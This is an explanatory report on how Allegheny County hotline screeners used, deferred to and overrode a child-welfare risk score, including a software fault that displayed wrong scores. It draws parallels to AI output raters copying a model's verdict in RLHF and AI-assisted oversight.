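# Child welfare screening overrides and human deference in AI-assisted oversight

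## How call screening and the labelling of AI outputs work

Staff at child protection hotlines in the United States take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to send for investigation. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have seen a computer-generated risk score before deciding. AI companies also rely on human judgment. They have people, known as raters or annotators, compare and label the outputs of AI systems, and they use the results to train, evaluate and monitor those systems. Some raters now see an AI's opinion of an output before they give their own. Both jobs raise the question of how much of a judgment is still the person's own when they see a machine's answer first.

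The county leaves hotline screening decisions to people, and a person who always agreed with the score would add nothing to it. In AI training, the system learns to match human judgments. If a rater repeats an AI system's judgment, the next system learns it as if a person had made it.

### One report's path through the hotline

Suppose a teacher calls about two siblings who arrive at school hungry and whose mother drinks heavily. State law requires the county to investigate all Child Protective Services (CPS) reports, which cover physical and sexual abuse and severe neglect, whatever the score. General Protective Services (GPS) reports cover matters such as neglect, truancy and substance use by parents. The county may investigate these ("screen in") or close them without an investigation ("screen out"), according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening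 Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). The score can therefore change what happens only for GPS reports. The teacher's report is a GPS report, like most that the county receives (11,751 of 15,768 in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019)).

The screener, the hotline worker who handles the report, takes down the teacher's account and looks up the family in an application called Client View. It holds the county's own records, including past dealings with child welfare, mental health, drug and alcohol, and homeless services. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), by the screening tool's designers, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, reported that staff could not efficiently read everything on every parent, sibling and other adult in a household, and that the county had no way to make them weigh it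 consistently. A screener might consider a father's recent criminal record in one case and miss a similar record in the next.

Next the screener rates risk and safety. In the procedure that Vaithianathan and colleagues describe, the screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which returns a score from 1 to 20. The screener's ratings are therefore on file before the score appears, although the decision comes afterwards. Some reports get no score because the county holds nothing on anyone involved beyond details such as age, gender and address. About 10 percent of reports in April 2017 went unscored for this reason.

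Staff have not always followed the procedure. In late 2017, when they were short-staffed and receiving more calls, they sorted reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. A week or two later, some of the reports they had judged probably not serious turned out to have high scores. Allegheny County DHS admitted it had been lucky to notice, and it now monitors how long reports wait.

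For the highest-risk reports, the screen also displays the words "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the flag only makes investigation the default. A supervisor may override it, and the county then documents and reviews the override. Accounts differ on who makes the ordinary screening decision. According to the county's 2019 answers, only supervisors make it, after hearing the screener's recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the screener as deciding and needing a supervisor's approval only to close a flagged report. In both accounts, one person cannot override the flag alone.

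If they screen the teacher's report in, a caseworker investigates and the county then decides whether to open a case for services. In limited cases, staff first make a shorter visit, called a field screen, to see whether a full investigation is warranted. The investigator never sees the score. Allegheny County DHS confirmed in April 2024 that this was still the rule and that no later caseworker sees it either. The score can therefore affect which families the county investigates, but caseworkers cannot rely on it when deciding what the investigation found.

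### What the score predicts

The designers would have liked to predict what happens to a child when nobody steps in. No such data existed, because the county had investigated about half of the children in its past records and so altered what came next. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were too rare to model. For GPS reports, a finding that maltreatment had occurred did not have a meaningful enough definition to use. Vaithianathan and colleagues settled on two substitutes, one for each branch of the decision:

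- the probability that the child would enter foster care within two years, given that the county screened the report in;
- the probability that someone would report the child again within two years, given that the county screened the report out.

The designers fitted the two models to 76,964 records of referred children from April 2010 to April 2014. Of more than 800 candidate variables, 112 received a weight, drawn from sources such as earlier reports, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioural health treatment. They left race out because it barely improved accuracy, and warned that other variables, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it. The first version did not use the caller's allegations, so the screener had information that the model lacked.

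The tool then turned each probability into a rank from 1, for the bottom 5 percent of predicted risk, to 20, for the top 5 percent. The screen showed the highest rank that any child on the report received from either model. If the older sibling in the teacher's report ranked 9 for removal from home and 12 for re-referral, and the younger ranked 14 and 16, the screener saw 16. That 16 predicted re-referral, not removal, but the screener could not tell this from the number alone. The mandatory flag appeared only when at least one child ranked 18 or higher on the removal model, so a report could show a 20 for re-referral and carry no flag.

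The county chose the threshold with deaths and near-deaths in mind, and the flagged group included 60 of the 123 such cases in its records. Overall accuracy was moderate. The designers first reported that, given one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the removal model would rank the first child higher 76 percent of the time. The county has since said that the figure at launch was 70 percent, and that the way the data had been split inflated an earlier, higher figure.

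The table below compares the first version's categories on two outcomes. The shares and removal rates come from historical records that Vaithianathan and colleagues scored retrospectively. The last column shows the decisions that Allegheny County DHS reported for December 2016 to November 2018, when the tool was in use.

| Category on the screen | Share of past reports | Removed from home within two years | Screened in with the tool in use |
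|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% | 61% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 47% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 42% |
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 31% |
| No score | – | – | 23% |

The ranking does distinguish levels of risk, since removal was about twelve times as common in the flagged group as in the low group. But more than three-quarters of the flagged group did not enter foster care within two years. A high score means that a child is at higher risk than other reported children, but not necessarily in danger.

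A second version replaced the first in late 2018. It dropped the re-referral model, partly because being reported again was only loosely connected to serious abuse, and partly because screeners did not find the calls that scored high on it convincing. It also added the current allegations as an input, at the screeners' request. The county added the opposite default for some low-risk reports, so staff now have to override the tool to investigate them. According to the county's April 2024 description, the tool shows a "high-risk protocol" label when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the household, and a "low-risk protocol" label when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older. For high-risk reports the label replaces the number, so the screener sees what is in effect a recommendation.

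The tool is still in use. Allegheny County DHS's page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense as a model that supports screeners and supervisors and does not replace their professional judgment.

### From a rating to a trained model

A rater's task looks slighter than a screener's. The rater reads a request, reads two or more answers that a language model produced, and marks which is better, or gives a single answer a score or a label such as "harmful". The main use of these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

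1. Raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, for instance which is less harmful.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their answers, perhaps by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can give a score to any output.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it becomes likelier to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

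Some related methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the last two steps and train on the preferences directly. Either way, a rater's judgment about one pair of answers affects how the model responds to requests the rater never read. A mistake that many raters share can become part of how the system behaves, whereas a screener's mistake affects the family in the report.

The harm done when raters copy a model's verdict depends on what the developer wants from the raters, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and copying then does little damage, provided the model already agrees with the designers. They may supply independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, in which case copying leads the developer to mistake the model's opinion for evidence from a separate source.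 Or they may hold some authority over how the system behaves, as representatives of the wider public. If they copy the model in that role, its verdict replaces a decision that was supposed to belong to the public.

Despite these dangers, developers show raters AI output beyond the answers they are judging because people can no longer check some outputs well without help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for keeping very capable AI systems safe, gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify a contract of several thousand pages, which makes a single rating prohibitively expensive. A second AI could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether it is one. The aim is an oversight signal, meaning the human judgments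 that train, evaluate or monitor a system, as good as if the person had understood all the AI's reasons for the output and had unlimited time to reflect.

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained models to critique code written by other models. Raters who worked with the critiques caught more bugs than raters who worked alone.

The Google DeepMind plan names "over-reliance" as a risk of giving raters AI help. A rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater. Researchers can measure this by comparing raters with and without help on the items where the AI is wrong. If the helped raters do worse on those items, they are over-relying on the AI, even if their average over all items is higher. Contamination is broader and covers any change in a human judgment caused by seeing a model's output,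 including improvements.

Ratings made without AI help also contain errors. Shah and colleagues note that reward models tend to favour longer answers, and suggest that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on length as a sign of quality. They also list a bias towards answers that match the rater's own beliefs. AI help would therefore be worthwhile, even with some contamination, if it removed more error than it introduced.

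### Following the machine, overriding it, and being right

Psychologists and computer scientists have described two opposite ways people misuse automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available information contradicts it. For example, a screener might stop opening family records whenever the score is low, and miss entries that would have changed the decision. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm, often after seeing it make a mistake. A screener might see a score of 19 on a report that turns out to be a quarrel between neighbours, then discount correct high scores for months.

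De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the mistakes that automation bias produces into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the algorithm did not signal a problem. For example, a caller describes a nine-year-old left alone overnight, but the county has few records on the family, and the screener closes the report because the score is only 3. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong signal. For example, the county's records still place a violent former partner in the home, and the screener orders an investigation because the score is high, even though the caller explains that he moved away two years ago.

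Whether people defer too much to a machine or distrust it seems to depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, broadly defined, such as monitoring a cockpit or reading a medical case, where a person could in principle know the right answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts of human behavior, where every predictor, human or machine, is sometimes wrong. Call screening is largely forecasting. Rating AI outputs is often closer to diagnosis, since a bug is either in the code or not, though some ratings, such as a choice between two styles of apology, have no right answer. If this pattern holds, raters who check facts or code would be more inclined than call screeners to follow the machine. This is a guess based on studies with very different people and stakes, and it needs direct evidence.

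Earlier studies found that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on automated advice, and that having to answer for one's decisions reduces automation bias. Hotline supervisors must justify an override in writing when they screen out a high-risk report, but they do not have to justify accepting the default.

The share of recommendations that people override does not by itself show how good their judgment is. By the county's figures, staff screened out 39 percent of the reports that carried the first version's mandatory flag. Suppose that, in line with the historical rate, 22 of every 100 flagged reports involve a child who will enter foster care within two years. Staff who screen out 39 of the 100 might screen out none of those 22 reports, or all 22 along with 17 others, and the override rate would be the same.

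An override does not always mean that the screener thinks the score is wrong. The score estimates one kind of long-term risk, while a decision to investigate also depends on what the caller said, recent investigations and the county's resources. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore separate adherence from trust: a screener may believe the estimate and still judge that other factors matter more in this case. Allegheny County DHS explained its override rate in a way that fits this distinction. It wrote that many flagged children are older and that the allegations about them do not feel like abuse or neglect to screening staff. It added that, according to hospital data, these children are at elevated risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. The county took this as a reason to consider steering them to services outside child welfare, so it did not treat every such override as simply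 a mistake.

Agreement with the algorithm is just as hard to interpret. A screener who investigates a flagged report may have deferred to the flag, or may have reached the same view from the call and the records. Deference means adopting the algorithm's answer when one's own would have differed, so a researcher can detect it only by knowing what the screener would have decided without the score. To judge whether the deference did harm, the researcher must also know whether the score was right. The hotline's records provide partial substitutes for both pieces of information. Screeners enter risk and safety ratings before running the tool, which give some indication of what they would have decided without it. For a period when a software fault displayed wrong scores, the records also show the scores screeners should have seen.

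## What screeners did when the displayed score was wrong

During the first year and a half of the tool's use in Allegheny County, a software fault often showed screeners the wrong score. Researchers later recalculated the scores from correct inputs. To see whether screeners had gone along with the errors, they compared each decision with both the shown score, which the screener saw, and the assessed score, which the same model gives when its inputs are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to run such a test as a randomised field trial, which would mean misinforming hotline staff about real children. They analysed the records in 2020 and again in 2022, and the second analysis weakened one of the conclusions of the first.

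### How the fault changed the scores

When a screener ran the tool, the software queried the county's databases for the model's inputs, such as the number of earlier reports about a child's mother. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so the model would score a family with five earlier reports as if it had none. Because earlier reports usually raise predicted risk, the fault tended to make scores too low, but it could also make them too high. Allegheny County DHS has explained that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, so losing the record of those benefits may have raised it.

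Neither analysis explains why the queries failed, but the county's list of technical lessons includes a likely cause. Programmers had written some variables to search the finalised data tables, but during a call the information is normally still in temporary tables. Researchers had checked the software before launch on historical reports, whose data were already complete, so this kind of fault would not have shown up.

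Some mismatches between the two scores came from ordinary updates to the county's records as a case developed. The county may learn that a different adult was responsible, or change how it records someone's role in the household. The recalculation used this later information, which the screener could not have had. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to move the score less than the failed queries did.

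In 2022 De-Arteaga and colleagues counted 10,946 reports from the period when the tool was in use. The displayed score was too low in 5,836 of them (53 percent), too high in 2,652 (24 percent) and correct in 2,458 (22 percent). Only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points on the 20-point scale, but even a small error could remove the mandatory flag. If a report's riskiest child scored 17 for removal from home instead of the correct 18, the report lost the flag. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the flag, 1,958 did not. Only 41 of the 932 flags displayed were wrong.

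Screeners noticed some of the wrong scores. In early 2017, a consulting firm hired by the county surveyed 18 of the 21 call screeners. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports the results. Thirteen screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, given what they knew about the family. Two said this happened a moderate amount of the time, three said rarely, and nobody said never. Nine said they responded by telling a supervisor, and three said they went back to the records. More than three-quarters of the displayed scores differed from the assessed score, so these answers suggest that most errors were too small to notice or that screeners missed them.

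The screeners do not seem to have worked out that the odd scores had a common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. The screen also had no button for reporting a suspicious score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) announced one for July 2018, after the period the two analyses cover.

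### The first analysis

The 2020 analysis covered 11,802 reports, with 27,575 child records. De-Arteaga and colleagues left out reports that had no score. They also left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, because screeners had no decision to make about those.

Screeners were more likely to investigate a report when its displayed score was too low, although nothing on the screen indicated the error. Among reports that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30 percent otherwise. For example, if a family's records failed to load properly and its report displayed 13 instead of 18, screeners were about twice as likely to investigate it as a report that correctly displayed 13.

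Across the whole scale, decisions followed the assessed score more closely than the shown score. Screeners investigated around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest shown scores, but only a very small fraction of those with the lowest assessed scores. The reports they investigated despite a low shown score were therefore mostly ones that a correct calculation would have ranked higher. When a report should have carried the mandatory flag, screeners were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score appeared, even if the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

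There was less of a pattern when the displayed score was too high. Screeners investigated overestimated reports less often than others with the same displayed score, but only at the top of the scale. They sent 66 percent of all flagged reports for investigation, and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the difference as a sign that screeners could recognise a false flag, and found it surprising because closing a flagged report required a supervisor's approval.

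That 57 percent is based on very few reports. If the 2020 data contained about as many false flags as the 41 that the same researchers counted two years later, about two dozen were investigated, and the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. The true rate could easily be the same as for flagged reports in general.

### The 2022 regression

The groups may have differed in ways that raw percentages don't show. For example, the reports with scores that were too low may have reached stricter screeners, or arrived during the school year, when teachers make more of the calls. In a second paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga and colleagues used a logistic regression to adjust for such differences. They fitted it to 23,626 reports, 12,680 from before the tool's launch and 10,946 from after.

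A logistic regression works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If screeners investigate 50 of 100 reports, the odds are 1. If they investigate 63, the odds are about 1.7. In simplified form, the model was:

log odds of screening in = assessed score and flag + whether the tool was in use + errors in the display + month + individual screener + type of allegation

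The regression included four yes-or-no terms for display errors: score too low, score too high, flag missing, and flag shown by mistake. Raising *e* to the power of a term's coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change when that error is present. A coefficient of zero for "score too low" would mean that screeners treated these reports the same way as correctly displayed reports with the same assessed score. If the low number had led them to close reports, the coefficient should have been negative.

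Screeners had about 1.7 times the odds of investigating a report when its displayed score was too low, compared with a correctly scored report of the same assessed risk, season, screener and allegation (log-odds coefficient 0.53, 95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.64). In a linear version of the model, the probability of investigation was about 9 percentage points higher.

The table below converts all four coefficients into odds, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last column comes from a second regression, which used only investigated reports and estimated the odds that the investigation led to services for the family or the reopening of a closed case. The factors for flags apply in addition to those for scores, because a report with a wrong flag usually had a wrong score too.

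| Error in the display | Reports | Odds of screening in | Odds of services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 5,836 | × 1.70 (1.52–1.90) | × 2.76 (2.34–3.26) |
| Score too high | 2,652 | × 1.19 (1.07–1.32) | × 1.23 (0.97–1.55) |
| Flag missing | 1,958 | × 0.80 (0.69–0.93) | × 1.13 (0.92–1.40) |
| Flag shown by mistake | 41 | × 2.06 (0.98–4.32) | × 0.24 (0.08–0.72) |

The result for scores that were too low held up in every version of the model the researchers tried. One version used only the three months before launch and the three months starting in December 2016, after the county had fixed a separate problem that displayed newborns' scores as zero. Another allowed the score's effect to be nonlinear. Diagnostics showed that the main model fit the data imperfectly, particularly because the score's effect differed at the low and high ends.

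The first paper puts the overall rate of investigation at around 45 percent both before and after launch, while the second puts it at 63 percent before and 57 percent after. The first paper's rate is closer to the county's own figure of 48 percent for reports open to discretion between April 2010 and May 2016, published in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

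The papers used different samples, and neither reconciles the rates. In the first paper, investigators accepted 21 percent of investigated reports for services after launch. In the second, they accepted 17 percent of a larger investigated group. In both papers, between 9 and 10 of every 100 reports ended in services, so the difference lies in how many reports were counted as investigated. The second paper may have used a broader definition of screening in, which included more reports that ended without services. Percentages from the two papers should therefore not be compared.

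The second paper also examined whether overrides affected some families more than others. After launch, screeners investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. This gap of 9 percentage points was the same as before launch. If the county had instead investigated the same number of reports, choosing those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. Screeners did not follow the score more readily for one group than for the other. The actual gap was smaller because they also considered factors that the score left out. The simulation used the displayed scores, including the erroneous ones, so it may not reflect what a correctly working tool would have done.

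### Why the groups were not alike

The errors were not random. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained two models to predict the size of the error from other facts about the report, and both did substantially better than chance. This is to be expected, because a query can wrongly return zero only when the correct value is not zero, so the fault had little effect on families with no history in the county's records. Reports with scores that were too low would tend to involve families with longer histories, and perhaps more worrying calls as well.

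This helps to explain why screeners investigated underestimated reports more often than correctly scored ones. If they had corrected the errors perfectly, they would have treated both kinds of report the same, and the coefficient would have been about zero. A low displayed score is hardly a reason to investigate, so the underestimated reports were probably riskier than even the assessed score indicated.

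If so, the result could hide some deference. Suppose that, with correct scores on the screen, screeners would have investigated 75 percent of the underestimated reports and 50 percent of the others. Suppose also that, because of the low scores, they closed some of the first group and investigated only 63 percent. The regression would still show odds of investigation 1.7 times as high for the underestimated group, but it would not show the 12 percentage points lost to deference. The researchers could not measure this loss by applying the same fault to reports from before launch, because neither they nor the county could reproduce it. Their evidence rules out screeners blindly following the score, but the score may still have had some influence.

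The missing flags suggest that some influence of this kind did exist. Among reports whose displayed scores were too low, losing the flag cut the odds of an investigation by about a fifth (the "flag missing" coefficient is −0.22). In the linear version, the probability of an investigation fell by 4.5 percentage points. Investigators were no less likely to offer services to the families whose reports had lost the flag, so lower risk does not seem to explain the drop. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that 86 percent of the reports that lost their flag also had a score that was too low, so they add the coefficients for the missing flag and the low score. The total of 0.31 is still positive, which means screeners were more likely to investigate these reports than correctly displayed ones. This comparison is less informative, though, because the reports with both errors were probably riskier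 to begin with. The missing flag probably left some children without an investigation, but far fewer than if screeners had relied on the flag.

The assessed score is an imperfect standard for judging screeners' decisions. It comes from a moderately accurate model, so a screener who departs from it may be right. It also draws on facts the county learned later, so the screener's decision may have partly influenced the score. Suppose a screener refers a family for investigation, and the investigator discovers that an uncle with a criminal record looks after the children. When the researchers recalculate the score, they may count the uncle's record, which would make the original score look too low. The screener would then appear to have spotted an error that did not exist at the time. The researchers believe such changes had little effect on scores, which is plausible, but the size of the effect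 is unknown.

It is also unclear whether screeners noticed the errors. Of the 18 screeners in the 2017 survey, five said they rarely or never used the tool to inform their recommendation on unflagged reports. When Hornby Zeller Associates asked why, three of the screeners who did not use it said they had made up their minds before running the score. Ignoring a wrong score protects the family as well as noticing the error would, but a screener who ignores every score also gets no benefit from the correct ones. Ignoring the tool cannot be the full explanation, though, because screening decisions as a group moved closer to the scores after launch.

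### Whether investigators agreed

As a second check, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at whether the county went on to open a case for the family, which the county calls "accept for service". *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, a manuscript about a north-eastern US county with a similar tool, explains that caseworkers and their supervisors may accept a family when they believe there is a continuing risk of maltreatment in the household. If screeners had investigated the underestimated reports for no good reason, caseworkers should have closed most of them without offering services.

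When the displayed score was too low, the extra investigations that screeners opened found families that caseworkers thought needed help. In the 2020 analysis, among investigated reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, caseworkers accepted families for services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The 2022 regression, which also counted reopened cases, estimated that the odds of services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high for reports scored too low as for correctly scored reports with the same assessed score.

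This check works only if caseworkers had not seen the score, because otherwise they might have deferred to it themselves. The rule hiding the score from them was already in force in these years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services stated the rule in August 2018 and confirmed in 2019 that it had applied without exception since the tool was introduced, including to the supervisors who decided whether to open a case.

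Still, according to Hornby Zeller Associates, caseworkers had access to the information that screeners collected from the county's records, and used it to plan and carry out their investigations. If a long history of past reports raises a statistical model's estimate of risk and makes both the screener and the caseworker more worried about a family, all three assessments will tend to agree even when the history is misleading. The caseworker also knows that a colleague thought the report worth investigating. Agreement between screeners and caseworkers is therefore good evidence that screeners were not acting at random, but weaker evidence that they were right.

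The more serious gap is that nobody investigated the reports that screeners closed. Any errors of omission would be among those reports, which the second check does not cover. By the second paper's figures, screeners investigated about 77 percent of the reports that should have carried a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. That leaves roughly 450 closed reports with a missing flag. Some of those closures may have been sensible, as many overrides of visible flags may have been, but the data contain no outcome that would distinguish sensible closures from mistakes.

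### Scores that were too high, and false flags

Overestimated scores seem to have done little harm when they did not trigger a flag. Screeners had about 1.2 times the odds of investigating these reports (coefficient 0.174). This could be mild deference, but caseworkers were no less likely to offer services to the investigated families, so the extra investigations may have been justified. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the effect was largest among reports with low assessed scores, where an inflated number may have worried screeners who would otherwise have closed the report.

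The 41 false flags are more troubling. For a report with both a false flag and an inflated score, the combined coefficient is 0.895, or about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation. That would raise an even chance of investigation to about 71 percent. The p-value is 0.02, so an effect at least this large would appear about 2 percent of the time if false flags made no difference. The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01, stricter than the more common 0.05, so they did not count this as an established effect. With so few reports, the estimate is very imprecise, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight increase to about five times the odds.

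The outcomes are consistent with this. Among investigated reports, those with a false flag and an inflated score had about 0.3 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case as similar, correctly scored reports. Errors of commission would produce this pattern, because the flag would prompt investigations that caseworkers then found unnecessary. This result also narrowly misses the researchers' threshold, and it rests on even fewer reports because screeners had closed some of the 41.

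This is compatible with the 2020 finding that screeners investigated falsely flagged reports less often than other flagged reports, because the two analyses made different comparisons. The 2020 analysis compared falsely flagged reports with all flagged reports, most of which really were high-risk. The other analysis compared them with unflagged reports that had similar assessed scores. Suppose screeners investigate 45 percent of unflagged reports at a given level of risk, 57 percent of falsely flagged reports at that level, and 66 percent of flagged reports overall. They are then partly discounting the false flag and partly following it, and the 2020 comparison could detect only the discounting.

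There is therefore strong evidence that screeners often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low, but only weak evidence that they followed flags triggered by wrongly high scores. Much of this difference comes from the fault, which produced thousands of wrongly low scores and only 41 false flags. If the fault had mostly inflated scores instead, the record might have been much less reassuring.

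But the two errors also differed in how hard they were to correct. In the version of the tool then in use, screeners who distrusted a low score could recommend an investigation without any special procedure, but they needed a supervisor to override a flag. Closing a report may also feel more dangerous than investigating it, since the child might later come to harm. If these pressures explain the pattern, the direction of the errors people miss will depend on the job and its rules. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a contrasting case from criminal courts. In a 2012 study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh.

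### Conditions that may have helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues credit three features of the hotline for the corrections, based on their analysis and conversations with county staff. They could not vary these features, so their explanation is informed opinion rather than a finding.

Screeners could still see the correct records, because the fault affected the data the model received and not what the county's other applications displayed. If the model had counted a family's five earlier reports as zero, a screener who opened the file would still find all five. The survey suggests that screeners usually checked the records before the score appeared. More than 60 percent said that they rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score, mostly because they had already done so. They also had time to look. Before the tool was introduced, screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates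 that a search of the county's Client View application usually took 10 to 15 minutes, and several said that it could take an hour or more. Without the records, or the time to read them, a screener would have had only the caller's account to check a wrong score against.

The second factor is experience. Many screeners had learned to read the records and reach a decision before any score existed. Full-time screeners in the 2017 survey had been in the job for nine years on average. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well, and suggest that new staff may need training in using the records directly. The data end in December 2017, when most of the workforce presumably still remembered working without the tool, so they are weak evidence of how a hotline would cope with a similar fault ten years later.

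The third is that the tool gave a score without an explanation. An explanation might have helped, because a screener who read "no earlier reports" next to a family with five would have seen at once that something was wrong. But screeners might also have trusted the explanation as a convenient summary and stopped opening the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think errors of omission would then have been more likely.

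Screeners saw some explanation alongside the score. Hornby Zeller Associates' first survey, in September 2016, included a question about a "dynamic text" that accompanied the tool, and in the second survey a screener mentioned a narrative field listing factors behind the score. Half of the 16 people in the first survey said they searched Client View every time or almost every time after reading the text. The explanation did not stop these screeners from checking. It is unclear how much the text revealed about the model's inputs, so the hotline is a poor test of whether explanations make people more or less careful.

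The software also locked screeners' risk and safety ratings once it displayed the score, which may have mattered, although neither paper gives this as a reason. A screener who had rated a family as high-risk could not then revise that rating to match a score of 4, and a supervisor could see both. One screener complained about the lock in the survey and asked to be able to change the ratings afterwards. To find out how much each of these features contributed, researchers would have to change one at a time, which they can do in laboratory studies that alter scores on purpose, but not with reports about real children.

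## What changed when the tool and its default recommendation arrived

The software fault in Allegheny County showed how screeners treated wrong scores, but not how much the tool changed their decisions overall. A randomised trial could have measured that, but the county decided against one, mainly for practical reasons, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). In place of a control group, researchers have had to use decisions from before the launch, reports that the tool could not affect and, in a county in the western United States, meetings where a technical problem kept the score off the screen.

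The tool can influence a decision by giving screeners information and by setting a default. A screener who sees a score of 16 may decide that the family is at greater risk than the call suggested, but is free to ignore the score. The mandatory flag also gives information, but it sets a default that only a supervisor can override. A screener who still considers the report harmless may let the investigation go ahead to avoid the trouble of asking for an override.

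### Decisions before and after the launch

The county hired Stanford University researchers through a competitive contract to evaluate the first version independently. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months of use, when many families received no score.

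The earlier period stands in for a control group, but decisions were not steady before the launch. The share of children screened in had been falling by 0.45 percentage points a month, and it levelled off once the tool arrived. The tool's apparent effect therefore depends on the comparison. On average, staff screened in 48 percent of children before the launch and 46 percent after, which suggests that the tool slightly reduced investigations. If the earlier decline had continued, the rate by the middle of the later period would have been about 6 points lower than it was. By that comparison the tool increased investigations, though nobody knows whether the decline would have continued.

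Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also asked whether staff got better at choosing which reports to investigate. They counted a screen-in as accurate if the county took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within two months. The share of accurate screen-ins jumped about 10 percentage points above its earlier trend (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13). The gain was smaller when they compared the two periods' averages and adjusted for differences between the children and households. By that measure, the share rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent, or roughly 24 more children a month. Decisions to close reports did not improve. The share of closed reports not followed by another within two months fell from 84.7 to 83.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

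At the same time, the county lowered the age limit for required field screens (short visits) from households with a child under 7 to those with a child under 4. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, also began recommending decisions. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the score. The later period also overlaps with the software fault, so the evaluation measured a tool that often displayed the wrong number.

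The county had also hoped for more consistent decisions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the 11 screeners who handled at least 350 reports in each period. They found no significant change in how much these screeners differed from one another, though with so few people they could have detected only a large change.

### How much the default added

From December 2016 to November 2018, staff screened in 61 percent of flagged reports, a figure the county calls the concurrence rate. This rate overstates the flag's influence, because staff would have investigated many of these reports anyway.

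In a second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) studied the later version of the tool, which had high-risk and low-risk protocols. They calculated the scores it would have given to children reported before any tool existed. Staff had investigated 51 percent of the children who would have fallen under the high-risk protocol. If the same was true of reports flagged by the first version, its flag raised the investigation rate by only about 10 percentage points. The flags missing during the software fault also suggest a modest effect, of about 4.5 points.

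The later default appears to have been much stronger. The table compares screen-in rates from January 2015 to July 2016 with those from late October 2019 onwards, without adjusting for other differences between the periods.

| Category in the later version | What staff see | Screened in before any tool | Screened in with the later version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Label; closing the report needs a supervisor's approval | 50.8% | 81.9% | +31.1 |
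| High | Number | 51.9% | 52.9% | +1.0 |
| Medium | Number | 46.5% | 40.0% | −6.6 |
| Low | Number | 36.3% | 26.9% | −9.5 |
| Low-risk protocol | Label; investigating needs no approval | 31.3% | 19.5% | −11.8 |

Before the tool, staff investigated the top two groups at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the rate rose by 31 percentage points in the group with the default recommendation and hardly changed in the group with only a high score. If the score itself had caused most of the increase, the rate should have risen in the second group too.

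Part of the 31 points came from a separate change in how the county handled new reports about families who already had an open case. Before September 2017, it usually closed these reports, but by the time of the second evaluation it usually investigated them. Such families made up 13 to 15 percent of the records, and probably a larger share of the high-risk group, because past involvement with child welfare raises the score. When Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted for this and other differences, they still found a substantial rise under the high-risk protocol, while the rate in the "high" group fell.

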